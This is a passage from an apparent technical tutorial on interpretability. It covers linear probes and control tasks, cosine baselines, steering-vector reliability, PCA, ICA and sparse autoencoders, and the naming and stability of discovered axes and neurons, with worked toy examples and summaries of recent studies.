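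On embeddings from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its extra 0.1 point of accuracy is not evidence that ELMo stores grammar in a non-linear form. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because words are easier to identify from the first.

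Random control labels should depend on whatever shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 of the main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

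*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to selectivity as a measure. Its method, which extracts labels by prompting a language model, predicted 74% of the random part-of-speech labels correctly. This made it look like the least selective method, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Each random label depends only on the word, and an embedding usually records which word it came from. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily the probe can identify the word, as well as on how much it can memorise.

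High selectivity does not rule out a confounded label. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that the embedding encodes the target property. But a probe trained on the rough light swatches would also be highly selective, because it would predict their lightness far better than it would predict random labels. The mean-difference direction from the same sample would still measure mostly texture.

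### Baselines and confounds

Random directions are a useful baseline when one property dominates the variance. In the toy space, texture contributes 9 of the 10.25 units of total variance. The direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has no special connection with texture, but its scores correlate at 0.94 with texture and only 0.16 with lightness. A correlation of 0.94 would therefore be unremarkable for a supposed texture direction, though it would be impressive for a lightness direction.

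Another baseline is a probe trained on simple properties of the input, such as the words in a text or the average colour of an image. If it does as well as the probe on the embeddings, the result may not depend on anything the model computed. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) made this comparison for 201 mathematical concepts. Each concept's direction was the average embedding of texts about it minus the average over all concepts. These directions separated texts about the concept from other texts with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 from about a quarter of the way through the models onwards. Directions built the same way from word statistics reached 0.98. Both kinds of direction reflected how closely two concepts are related, but neither showed which one includes the other, for example that every group is a monoid but not every monoid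 is a group.

The models did contain this information. Gangloff trained a probe to tell true statements of the form "x is a c" from false ones, and tested it on types of structure not used in training. The hard cases were near misses, such as calling the symmetric group S₃, a non-abelian group, abelian. On these, the probe's AUROC was about 0.85 in a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.98 in one with 32 billion. The same probe failed when applied to word counts. Gangloff also found that a mean difference could capture much of this information if it was computed from questions about an object and read at the object's name. The original directions did not capture it because of the choice of texts, position and comparison group.

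Confounds are harder to detect because someone has to think of them first. The mean difference for the rough light swatches points along (3, 0, 0, 1). After scaling to length one, the light swatches score 1.58 on average and the dark ones −1.58. If a new sample has smooth light swatches and rough dark ones, the averages become −1.26 and 1.26, so the direction ranks the dark swatches above the light ones. The best test set is therefore one without the suspected confound, or with it reversed. Reading the highest-scoring examples often helps identify possible confounds.

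### How similar should two directions be?

If a direction stands for a stable property, fitting it again on a different sample should give a similar direction. To judge a reported cosine, we need to know what unrelated directions would give. Turn the space so that one of the two vectors lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d. In many dimensions its distribution is close to Gaussian, and the average size of a Gaussian variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected absolute cosine is therefore

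E|cos| ≈ √(2 / (πd))

| Dimensions | Expected absolute cosine | 95% of cosines lie within |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.10 | ±0.25 |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | ±0.031 |

A cosine of 0.2 is unremarkable in 64 dimensions but far larger than chance would produce in 4,096. The formula assumes that random vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. If embeddings with 4,096 coordinates vary mainly along 64 directions, unrelated mean differences will have cosines closer to 0.10 than to 0.012. Fitting directions to shuffled labels gives a baseline that accounts for this uneven variation.

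Sampling error also limits how high the cosine can go. Suppose the true mean difference is μ, and each fit uses n examples per class. The errors in the two class averages add noise with an expected squared length of V/n, where V is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates in both classes. When this noise is spread over many dimensions, the noise in one fit is nearly perpendicular to μ and to the noise in the other. The cosine between the two fits is then about

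‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + V/n) = ns / (1 + ns), where s = ‖μ‖² / V

Here s is the ratio of signal to noise. With 100 examples per class, the cosine between two fits is about 0.91 when s is 0.1 but only 0.5 when s is 0.01, even though both fits estimate the same direction.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measured how stable steering directions were for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. For most behaviours, the mean difference computed from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the one computed from 500 pairs. With 150 pairs, the similarity was above 0.95. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, so agreement with a fresh sample would be somewhat lower. Changing the prompts had a larger effect. Seven prompt types, with and without instructions or worked examples, gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour,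 but these directions steered the model about equally well on average.

### Rhetorical questions

Testing on another dataset catches directions that depend on the peculiarities of one source. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, show why good accuracy on the new dataset isn't enough. They trained probes to separate rhetorical questions from requests for information in two datasets. The first has 4,997 questions from Twitter, 47% of them rhetorical, each with the preceding tweet. The second has 971 paragraphs from Reddit, 63% of them rhetorical. For the main comparisons, they took the last token's embedding from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, reduced it to 64 dimensions with PCA, and used three kinds of probe: the mean difference, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine.

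| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC within Twitter, trained classifiers | about 0.85–0.9 |
| AUROC within Reddit, trained classifiers | about 0.8–0.85 |
| AUROC on the other dataset | about 0.7–0.8 |
| Cosine between Twitter and Reddit directions | about 0.2–0.4 |
| Overlap between the top 20% of texts | often below 0.2 |
| Overlap between the bottom 20% of texts | about 0.3–0.4 |

The two trained classifiers found almost the same direction within each dataset. Across datasets, the directions were related but far from identical, with angles of 66 to 78 degrees between them (cosines of about 0.41 to 0.21). Random directions in the full embedding space would have cosines of about 0.01, while random directions confined to the same 64 dimensions would average 0.10. Each dataset had its own 64 dimensions, so the right baseline lies between these two values.

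Two probes can have the same AUROC and still rank texts differently. Suppose texts A, B and C are rhetorical and D, E and F are not. One probe ranks them A, B, C, D, E, F and another ranks them C, B, A, F, E, D. Both have an AUROC of 1, but they rank different texts as the most rhetorical, and their rank correlation is only 0.54. Yao, Anand and colleagues found a similar difference when they scored the same texts with one direction from each of two datasets. For the trained classifiers, the rank correlation often fell to 0.5 or lower in the deeper layers.

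Yao, Anand and colleagues measured overlap as the number of texts in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Unrelated rankings would give 0.11. If two probes separated the Reddit classes perfectly but ordered the texts within each class independently, the overlap would be 0.19 at the top and 0.37 at the bottom. The reported values are close to these, so the probes appear to agree on little beyond which texts are rhetorical. The researchers think the overlap is lower at the top because rhetorical questions are more varied than informational ones. The unequal class sizes could produce this difference by themselves on Reddit, but not on Twitter, where slightly fewer than half the questions are rhetorical.

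The highest-scoring texts suggest what each direction detects. Long arguments in which rhetorical questions introduce each step tended to score highest on the Reddit direction, while short, abrupt questions tended to score highest on the Twitter direction. The top text on the Twitter direction, a paragraph of legal advice that ended in a joke, ranked 230th on the Reddit direction. The annotators had labelled the second text on the Twitter direction, a set of genuine questions about a dispute over visitation rights, as informational. Length may be a confound for both directions. The top 1% of texts averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit direction and 126 for the Twitter direction, compared with 58.5 for the whole collection, although 1% is at most ten texts.

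Yao, Anand and colleagues conclude that several directions carry different rhetorical cues. Some of the disagreement could have other causes. Trained classifiers subtract noise, which may differ between Twitter and Reddit, and sampling error may also have lowered the cosines because there were only 384 Reddit training examples. But neither would explain why the two directions favour such different kinds of text. A probe that transfers with an AUROC of 0.75 can therefore be adequate for sorting texts into two groups but a poor measure of how rhetorical each text is. In satellite embeddings, too, the direction for a property can rotate from one region to another.

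### Orthogonality and polytopes

Researchers have also used the arrangement of many directions as evidence that each one means what its label says. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, estimated vectors for 957 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. If moving along the "animal" vector makes the next word more likely to be an animal without favouring mammals over birds, then that vector should be perpendicular to the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors. They also predicted that alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish would form a polytope, a shape with one category vector at each corner. The vectors from Gemma-2B fitted both predictions, and the results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

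In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the random categories and untrained word vectors were nearly perpendicular and also formed polytopes. The polytopes are expected, because any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and in a space with thousands of dimensions another random point almost never falls inside the shape. Finding a polytope is therefore not evidence that a set of categories is meaningful.

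For the perpendicular vectors, Golechha and colleagues use made-up categories of letters. Suppose that the letters a to f have perpendicular word vectors of length one, that a, b and c are "bleggs", and that a is also a "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its members, then

blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)

lant − blegg = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0)

and their dot product is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The categories are meaningless, but the prediction holds exactly. It holds because lants are a subset of bleggs and the word vectors are perpendicular, which is roughly what rescaling by the inverse covariance produces in many dimensions.

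Park and colleagues answer this objection with two controls in the conference version of their paper. When they replaced the parent category with a random one, the cosine moved far from 0, which they took as evidence that high dimensions alone don't explain the result. But the same happens with the letters, where the cosine is −0.5 if the parent of "lant" is a category made of d, e and f, so this control can't distinguish real categories from invented ones.

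Their other control is more convincing. They estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so some of the child's words were missing from the parent's sample. The cosine moved to about −0.2 with shuffled word vectors but stayed near 0 with the real ones. Perpendicular word vectors would give −0.24 for a child category half the size of its parent, and −0.16 for one a quarter the size. The real vectors therefore contain some structure that comes from meaning. For instance, mammals missing from the animal sample still resemble the animals in it.

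This structure need not come from anything specific to language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reproduces the perpendicular pattern, including the displaced cosines for random parents, with embeddings based only on which words occur together. But when Gangloff applied Park and colleagues' estimator to mathematical structures, the resulting vectors weren't perpendicular in the predicted way.

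Park and colleagues also added the plant-to-animal vector to text embeddings. This raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average but changed the log odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. At the final layer, however, such a change is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two word vectors. The experiment therefore measures the same geometry again and doesn't show how earlier layers use these categories.

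### When steering is unreliable

A fair steering test at an earlier layer uses several strengths, compares the results with those from random vectors of the same length, and checks that the text stays coherent and that unrelated properties don't change. Yao, Anand and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B along the mean difference for rhetorical questions and asked GPT-5.1 to rate the questions Qwen wrote from 1 to 10. The ratings rose with steering strength, to around 7 at several layers. This shows that the direction affects rhetorical style, though the model may have other directions that do so too.

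Steering works much better for some properties than for others. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) tested 40 datasets and found that steering moved some examples opposite to the intended direction. The variation between datasets was somewhat similar across models, so it is partly a property of the data.

Braun looked for measurements on the training examples that would predict which behaviours can be steered. One was the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference across pairs. The other was the distance between the two class averages along the mean difference, divided by the typical standard deviation within a class. High values of either predicted larger steering effects and fewer examples that moved the wrong way. Braun suggests that steering fails when no single direction approximates the behaviour well, as would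 happen if the behaviour lay along a curve.

Separation along a trained classifier's weights is less informative. In Braun's data, even the behaviours that were hard to steer separated completely along these directions. Perfect separation was expected because each classifier had fewer training examples (1,000) than dimensions (4,096).

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the comparison to six models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. It measured steerability as the increase in the model's preference for the intended answer per unit of steering strength. The best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio s defined above, whose correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models. The average cosine with the mean difference did nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. The number of dimensions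 the differences occupied was a weak predictor.

They then created artificial embeddings with a known direction and many interfering ones. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions, but only −0.33 with the number of interfering features active at once. This agrees with the formula for sampling error, in which a lower ratio makes the direction estimated from a given number of examples less accurate. Vector length may also contribute to the correlation in real models, because a longer mean difference raises the ratio and, unless the vectors are first scaled to the same length, makes each unit of steering a larger change. The average cosine doesn't depend on length and predicts steerability almost as well, so length can't be the whole explanation. The experiments used only multiple-choice questions, and they don't show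 that improving the ratio would improve steering.

A direction that steers easily may also be imprecise. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how far they had to push along directions from sparse autoencoders to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Directions with many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need smaller pushes. The strongest rank correlation between crowding and the required push was −0.55, in a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B and disappeared in the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B. They explain that a push along a crowded direction also moves the embedding along its neighbours, some of which may promote refusal too. If so, a small required push is poor evidence that the direction stands for one specific thing. They did not measure what else the pushes changed.

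Steering can also fail because a direction that detects a concept well can be poor at making the model express it. Gangloff steered with the vectors for mathematical concepts and found an effect only within a narrow range of strengths, above which the text became incoherent. In texts about a related, narrower concept, steering the 7-billion-parameter model raised the frequency of the broader concept's name from 0.51 to at most 0.73 per 100 words. In unrelated texts, the name hardly ever appeared.

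Gangloff compared each concept's vector with the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name. For emotions, the average cosine was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.09 in the larger one, about four and six times the standard deviation for random directions. For mathematical concepts, the medians were 0.02 and 0.01. When Gangloff added an emotion's vector, the emotion's name typically ranked among the 60 tokens whose probability rose most. The names of technical mathematical concepts typically ranked in the thousands in the smaller model and the tens of thousands in the larger one.

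## Finding axes without labels

Most of the directions so far came from labelled examples, but principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse autoencoders need only the embeddings. Each method assumes that a different kind of direction is worth finding. PCA finds directions along which the embeddings vary a lot, ICA finds directions whose scores carry no information about one another, and sparse autoencoders find a set of directions of which each input uses only a few. An axis that fits its method's assumption may not match anything a person could name.

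### Principal component analysis

PCA subtracts the average embedding and then computes the covariance matrix C. The variance of the scores on a direction u is u · Cu. The first principal component is the unit vector that makes this variance as large as possible. The second does the same among the vectors at right angles to the first, and so on. Each component satisfies

Cu = λu

where λ is the variance along it. The variances of all the components add up to the total variance, so people usually report each one as a percentage. The first k scores also allow a more accurate reconstruction of the embeddings, in average squared error, than any other k linear scores.

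In the toy colour space, the four coordinates (3t, cos h, sin h, 0.5L) are uncorrelated, so C is diagonal. The variance is 3² = 9 for texture, 0.5 each for the cosine and sine of the evenly spread angle h, and 0.5² = 0.25 for lightness.

| Component | Property | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Texture | 9 | 87.8% |
| 2 | Hue | 0.5 | 4.9% |
| 3 | Hue | 0.5 | 4.9% |
| 4 | Lightness | 0.25 | 2.4% |

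Texture has such a large share of the variance because the model encodes it at three times its natural scale. Lightness comes last only because the model encodes it at half its natural scale, and a probe could still recover it without error. Discarding the fourth component as noise would remove lightness completely.

The two hue components have no fixed directions. Along (0, cos a, sin a, 0), the variance is 0.5 cos² a + 0.5 sin² a = 0.5 for every angle a, so any two perpendicular directions in the hue plane are equally good. In a real sample, the variances would differ slightly by chance, and PCA would return one particular pair. Another sample would give a different pair, and neither pair would be meaningful.

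A map of the first two components contains 92.7% of the variance but hides the hue circle. Suppose the second component happens to be cos h. Hues of 90 and 270 degrees, which are opposite each other on the circle, then both have a height of 0, so two swatches with these hues and the same texture land on the same spot. The circle appears only when the second component is plotted against the third. (PCA maps can also mislead in the other direction, by bending a simple gradient into an arch.)

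Scaling the coordinates first doesn't solve the problem. If we divide each one by its standard deviation, every direction in the toy space has a variance of 1, so PCA can't rank any axis above another.

PCA also has trouble when the writing directions of two properties aren't perpendicular. In the earlier example, being about cats adds (1, 0) to a text's embedding and being cheerful adds (1, 1). If each property is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other, the covariance matrix is [2, 1; 1, 1], and the first component is (0.85, 0.53), with 87% of the variance. This component is 32 degrees from the writing direction for cats and 13 degrees from the one for cheerfulness. A text's score on this component is 0.85 times the cat property plus 1.38 times cheerfulness, so cheerful texts about other subjects score higher than gloomy texts about cats.

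### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) can separate the two. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, explain it with several microphones in a room with several sources of sound. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the sources. If the rows of a matrix X are the recordings at each moment and the rows of S are the sounds, then X = SB for some unknown mixing matrix B. ICA looks for an unmixing matrix A such that the columns of

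S = XA

are as independent as possible. For embeddings, each row of X is an input, and each column of S contains the inputs' scores on one component.

Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Two scores are uncorrelated if neither helps a linear prediction of the other, but they are independent only if knowing one gives no information about the other. PCA uses only covariances, so it can't distinguish uncorrelated scores from independent ones. ICA also uses other properties of the distribution, such as skewness and kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are.

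The usual algorithm first whitens the data by applying PCA and dividing the scores on each component by their standard deviation. Every direction then has a variance of 1, and the only remaining step is to find a rotation. The second stage rotates the axes until the scores on them are as non-Gaussian as possible. This works because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions are each likely to contain a single source.

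In the cats example, the four possible embeddings are (2, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (−2, −1), which form a parallelogram. Whitening turns it into a square whose sides run along the two properties. Along a side, the scores are +1 or −1, and the average of their fourth powers is 1. Along a diagonal, the scores are √2, 0, 0 and −√2, and the average is 2. A Gaussian with the same variance would give 3, so the sides are less Gaussian than the diagonals, and ICA returns the side directions. In the original coordinates, its axes are (1, −1) and (0, 1), up to scale. These are the same reading vectors found earlier for cats and cheerfulness, but ICA finds them without labels.

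The second stage fails if the sources are Gaussian, because independent Gaussian variables with equal variance have the same distribution after any rotation. ICA can handle one Gaussian source but not two. It also can't choose axes for hue, because the cosine and sine of h are uncorrelated but not independent (their squares always add up to 1), and rotation leaves the circle unchanged. ICA gives no natural order to its components, whereas PCA ranks them by variance.

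Myntti and colleagues used ICA to test whether 25 text embedding models represent a translation as a shift along a few directions. For each model, they fitted 32 components to the embeddings of English sentences and their translations, subtracted the component scores within each pair, and measured how much of the difference was concentrated in a few components. For English and French, the differences in one strong translation model peaked clearly on one component, while those in a weaker model did not. Across ten languages, this concentration correlated with the models' scores on a test of matching translations, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.95.

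Shuffling the Greek translations, so that each English sentence had the wrong partner, reduced the correlation from 0.90 to 0.22. Shuffling doesn't change the average difference between English and Greek, but it makes the sentences in each pair differ in content too, which adds differences on the other components. So the original correlation probably depended on how closely each model matched the content of a sentence and its translation, as well as on the model having a direction for language.

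The result also depends on the number of components. In preliminary runs, large numbers produced no peak or the algorithm did not converge, which Myntti and colleagues attribute to their small and uniform datasets. They report that with smaller numbers, ICA reliably found the same structure from different random starts. ICA is still used on language models, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced an "ICA Lens" in November.

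### Sparse autoencoders

PCA and ICA can return at most one component per embedding dimension. If a model uses superposition to store more concepts than it has dimensions, neither method can give each concept its own axis. A sparse autoencoder can learn many more axes because it assumes that each input uses only a few of them.

The user first chooses the number of directions in the dictionary, m, and the number k that any one embedding may use. The SAE then computes a score for every direction and keeps the k largest positive ones:

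z = TopK(ReLU(W(x − b)))

ReLU sets negative scores to zero, TopK does the same to all but the k largest, and the entries of z that remain are called activations. The SAE rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum of dictionary directions, which are the columns of a matrix D:

x̂ = Dz + b

Training starts from random values of W and D and repeatedly adjusts them, along with b, to reduce the average squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Each row of W is a direction used to compute an activation from the input, and the matching column of D is the direction that activation adds to the reconstruction. Activations can't be negative, so a two-sided property such as lightness may need one direction for light and another for dark. A property that forms a loop, such as hue, has to be spread across several directions.

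Some SAEs replace the limit k with a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. The penalty discourages using many directions but also shrinks the activations that remain. Suppose the true activation is 1 and the penalty is 0.2 per unit. The SAE then minimises (1 − z)² + 0.2z, where z is the activation it assigns, and the minimum is at z = 0.9.

The five directions spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane show what sparsity adds. If exactly one of them is active at a time, all equally often, the variance is 0.5 in every direction, so PCA has no preferred axis, and it could return only two axes anyway. An SAE with m = 5 and k = 1 can represent the data exactly, because TopK keeps the active direction's score of 1 and removes the false readings on its neighbours. But if two directions 144 degrees apart are active together, their sum lies exactly along the direction between them, with length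 0.62. The SAE then activates only that middle direction, and the reconstruction is still perfect. A low reconstruction error therefore does not prove that an SAE has found the right concepts.

The blog post *Playing with Vision Embeddings* examines DINOv3, a model that turns a picture into 384 numbers without having learned any language. An SAE trained on its embeddings has 12,288 directions. A photograph of a path through a redwood forest activated 13 of them, with the three highest activations at 0.237, 0.165 and 0.115. The directions appeared to represent features such as trees, greenery, fences and paths. The strongest direction for a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, at 0.464, seemed to be specific to that bridge.

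SAEs also compare well with other methods of finding many directions. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su et al., 2025) compared several methods on 600,000 embeddings from each of four models that place images and text in the same space. When the methods could use the same number of directions per embedding, the SAEs rebuilt the embeddings more accurately than semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that allows no negative weights. The best SAE applied the limit k across a batch of embeddings, so complicated inputs could use more directions than simple ones.

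### Naming an axis

None of these methods names its axes. The most common way to name one is to look at the inputs that score highest on it. For PCA and ICA, the lowest-scoring inputs matter just as much, because the sign of a component is arbitrary. Inputs from the middle of the range help too, since the highest-scoring ones may be unusual.

If the inputs come with known attributes, such as brightness or date, we can also correlate the scores with them. With many axes, some correlations will be high by chance. Comparing 384 axes with 20 attributes gives 7,680 correlations, and with 100 inputs the largest would typically be nearly 0.4 even if nothing were related. A name chosen for an axis this way therefore needs checking on new inputs.

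For images, another option is to generate a picture that matches the axis. *Playing with Vision Embeddings* does this by adjusting the pixels of an image until its embedding points along the chosen direction. Cropped and altered versions of the picture must match as well, which is meant to keep the process from producing meaningless fine noise. The generated pictures have stronger colours and more contrast than photographs. They also tend to misplace or duplicate objects, so a picture with several copies of an object is weak evidence that the axis represents the number of objects.

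A language model can name an axis from the inputs that score highest on it. To test the name, another model can use it to predict which new inputs will score high. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, did this for neurons, the hidden units in a language model's layers. Given a written description, the judging model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is easy to rule out, so even a vague description such as "American geography" would do well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

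One axis can respond to several unrelated subjects, and its name may cover only some of them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes a direction in an SAE with 4,096 entries that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, and a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons, two groups of robots in the Transformers films. An SAE with 131,072 entries had separate directions for these subjects.

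A direction's name can also be too broad because another direction detects some of the cases the name covers. In an SAE with 2,048 entries, one direction seemed to detect texts beginning with "a". It responded to every text beginning with "ah" but to only 24% of those beginning with "ab", because a separate direction detected most of these. In the largest SAE, the direction for "a" responded to 95% of the "ab" texts. Someone who looked only at the highest-scoring texts in the smaller SAE would probably miss the gap. Peng and colleagues found that such gaps disappeared when they let the small SAEs use more directions per text, so too strict a limit on that number may be the main cause.

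Papadimitriou and colleagues describe a problem with naming a direction only after the inputs that activate it. Most directions in their SAEs responded almost exclusively to images or almost exclusively to text, yet many separated the two hardly better than chance when used as linear classifiers. They attribute this to the SAE keeping only the top k scores. Suppose that scores on some direction are Gaussian for both text and images, with text averaging 0.5 standard deviations higher. The best threshold classifies only 60% of inputs correctly. But if the SAE keeps only scores more than 2 standard deviations above the text average, it keeps 2.3% of texts and 0.6% of images, so nearly four fifths of the activations come from text. The name "text direction" would describe when the SAE uses this direction but not what it measures.

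### Two strawberry directions

*Playing with Vision Embeddings* shows that a plausible name for a direction isn't necessarily a good one. Two directions in the DINOv3 SAE, numbered 1511 and 2314, both produced pictures of strawberries. The part of each direction that lies along the other was then subtracted to bring out the difference. The resulting pictures suggested that 1511 was for a single strawberry and 2314 for a group. But the strawberry in the first picture was also large and whole, while some of those in the second were small or cut open, so the difference could have been one of number, size or wholeness.

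The first test shrank a picture of one strawberry from 224 pixels across to 16. As the strawberry got smaller, the activation of 1511 fell and that of 2314 rose. Below about 30 pixels, 2314 fell too. The second test kept the strawberries at 125 pixels and added more of them. Again 1511 fell and 2314 rose. The amount of red in the picture can't explain both results, because it decreases in the first test and increases in the second.

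The third test compared a large whole strawberry with a large sliced one.

| Picture | Direction 1511 | Direction 2314 |
|---|---|---|
| One large whole strawberry | 0.511 | 0.218 |
| One large sliced strawberry | 0.067 | 0.160 |

Slicing reduced the activation of 1511 by 87% and that of 2314 by 27%. The post concludes that 1511 responds to single, large, whole strawberries and 2314 to many small strawberries, whole or sliced. "Single strawberry" would have been a reasonable name for 1511 based on the generated picture alone, but it would have wrongly included the sliced strawberry.

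The new names may not be final. The photograph of the sliced strawberry was a close-up, so it differed from the photograph of the whole one in more than the slicing. It also activated direction 2314 more than direction 1511, although the strawberry was neither small nor one of many. Testing several photographs of each kind, with the same background and lighting, would give a more reliable answer. As noted in the post, nobody could do this by hand for all twelve thousand directions.

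### Stability

An axis that changes whenever someone repeats the analysis isn't worth naming. PCA finds the same axes every time on the same data, except that their signs can flip and axes with equal variance aren't unique. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different dictionaries that reconstruct the embeddings about equally well.

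Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs, each with 4,096 directions, on the same embeddings from the image-and-text model SigLIP2, changing only the random start. To compare two SAEs, they paired every direction in one with a direction in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine. That average was only 0.16. It rose to 0.92 when they compared only the 512 most used directions from each SAE, which accounted for about 99% of the total activation. The remaining 3,584 directions hardly matched, since their average must have been about 0.05 at most.

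Some of the rarely used directions had clear meanings, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts. An SAE can omit them with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Such a direction may represent a real concept, and its absence from a second SAE is not evidence that the model lacks that concept.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the training data from five images per text to five texts per image. Increasing the share of images or text produced more directions for that type of data, but the most-used directions seemed to stay the same. They judged this by looking at maps of the directions and did not measure it.

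Peng and colleagues measured how changing the data affects the directions found. They embedded 90 million texts with two large models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, and trained SAEs with 16,384 directions on five versions of the collection, including one with only the datasets based on Wikipedia and one with only the rest. They counted two directions as the same if their cosine was at least 0.7, and matched each direction with at most one other. Between 26% and 59% of an SAE's directions had a match in the SAE it was compared with. For PCA, the median proportion was 1% and the maximum was 15%.

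Chance can't explain the SAE matches. In 3,072 dimensions, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 0.018, so a cosine of 0.7 is about 39 standard deviations from zero. Some pairs of collections contained many of the same texts, which makes matches more likely. But the collections with and without Wikipedia had no datasets in common, and even the least similar pair of SAEs shared 26% of their directions.

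The low figure for PCA is partly due to ties, meaning components with nearly equal variances. A small change in the data can rotate tied components freely among themselves, as with the two hue components. A tie between only two components would still pass the test, because the old and new axes can always be paired so that neither pair is more than 45 degrees apart, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71. In a tie among dozens, most axes would fail, though the tied components together could still span nearly the same subspace in both collections. PCA may therefore be more useful for finding a stable subspace than stable individual axes.

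The SAEs were also fairly stable across sizes. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 entries. Peng and colleagues take this as support for the theory that embeddings are built from a fixed set of basic features. The matches show only that the method keeps finding the same directions, which need not have simple meanings.

These SAEs agreed more than those trained on SigLIP2, where the 512 stable directions made up only an eighth of the dictionary. The amount of data may be one reason, since Papadimitriou and colleagues used 600,000 embeddings from a single collection of captioned photographs, which would have few examples of rare concepts.

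### Single neurons and embedding coordinates

SAEs became popular partly because single neurons seemed hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons weren't a natural unit for human understanding, since many respond to a mixture of apparently unrelated inputs. Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE directions.

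Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations as separate neurons. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata argues that many neurons seem to mix unrelated things only because they pick up new triggers by association during training. One neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits behind it preliminary. The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

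*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seems to mix computer security with the Bible when judged by its inputs, but it promotes the word "John" in both contexts, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention John.

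A neuron with one job is easier to name, but a model may still need very many of them for each token. In a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one language model and increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models. For the same increase in error, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 21.5%. The largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons, because it has so many more in total.

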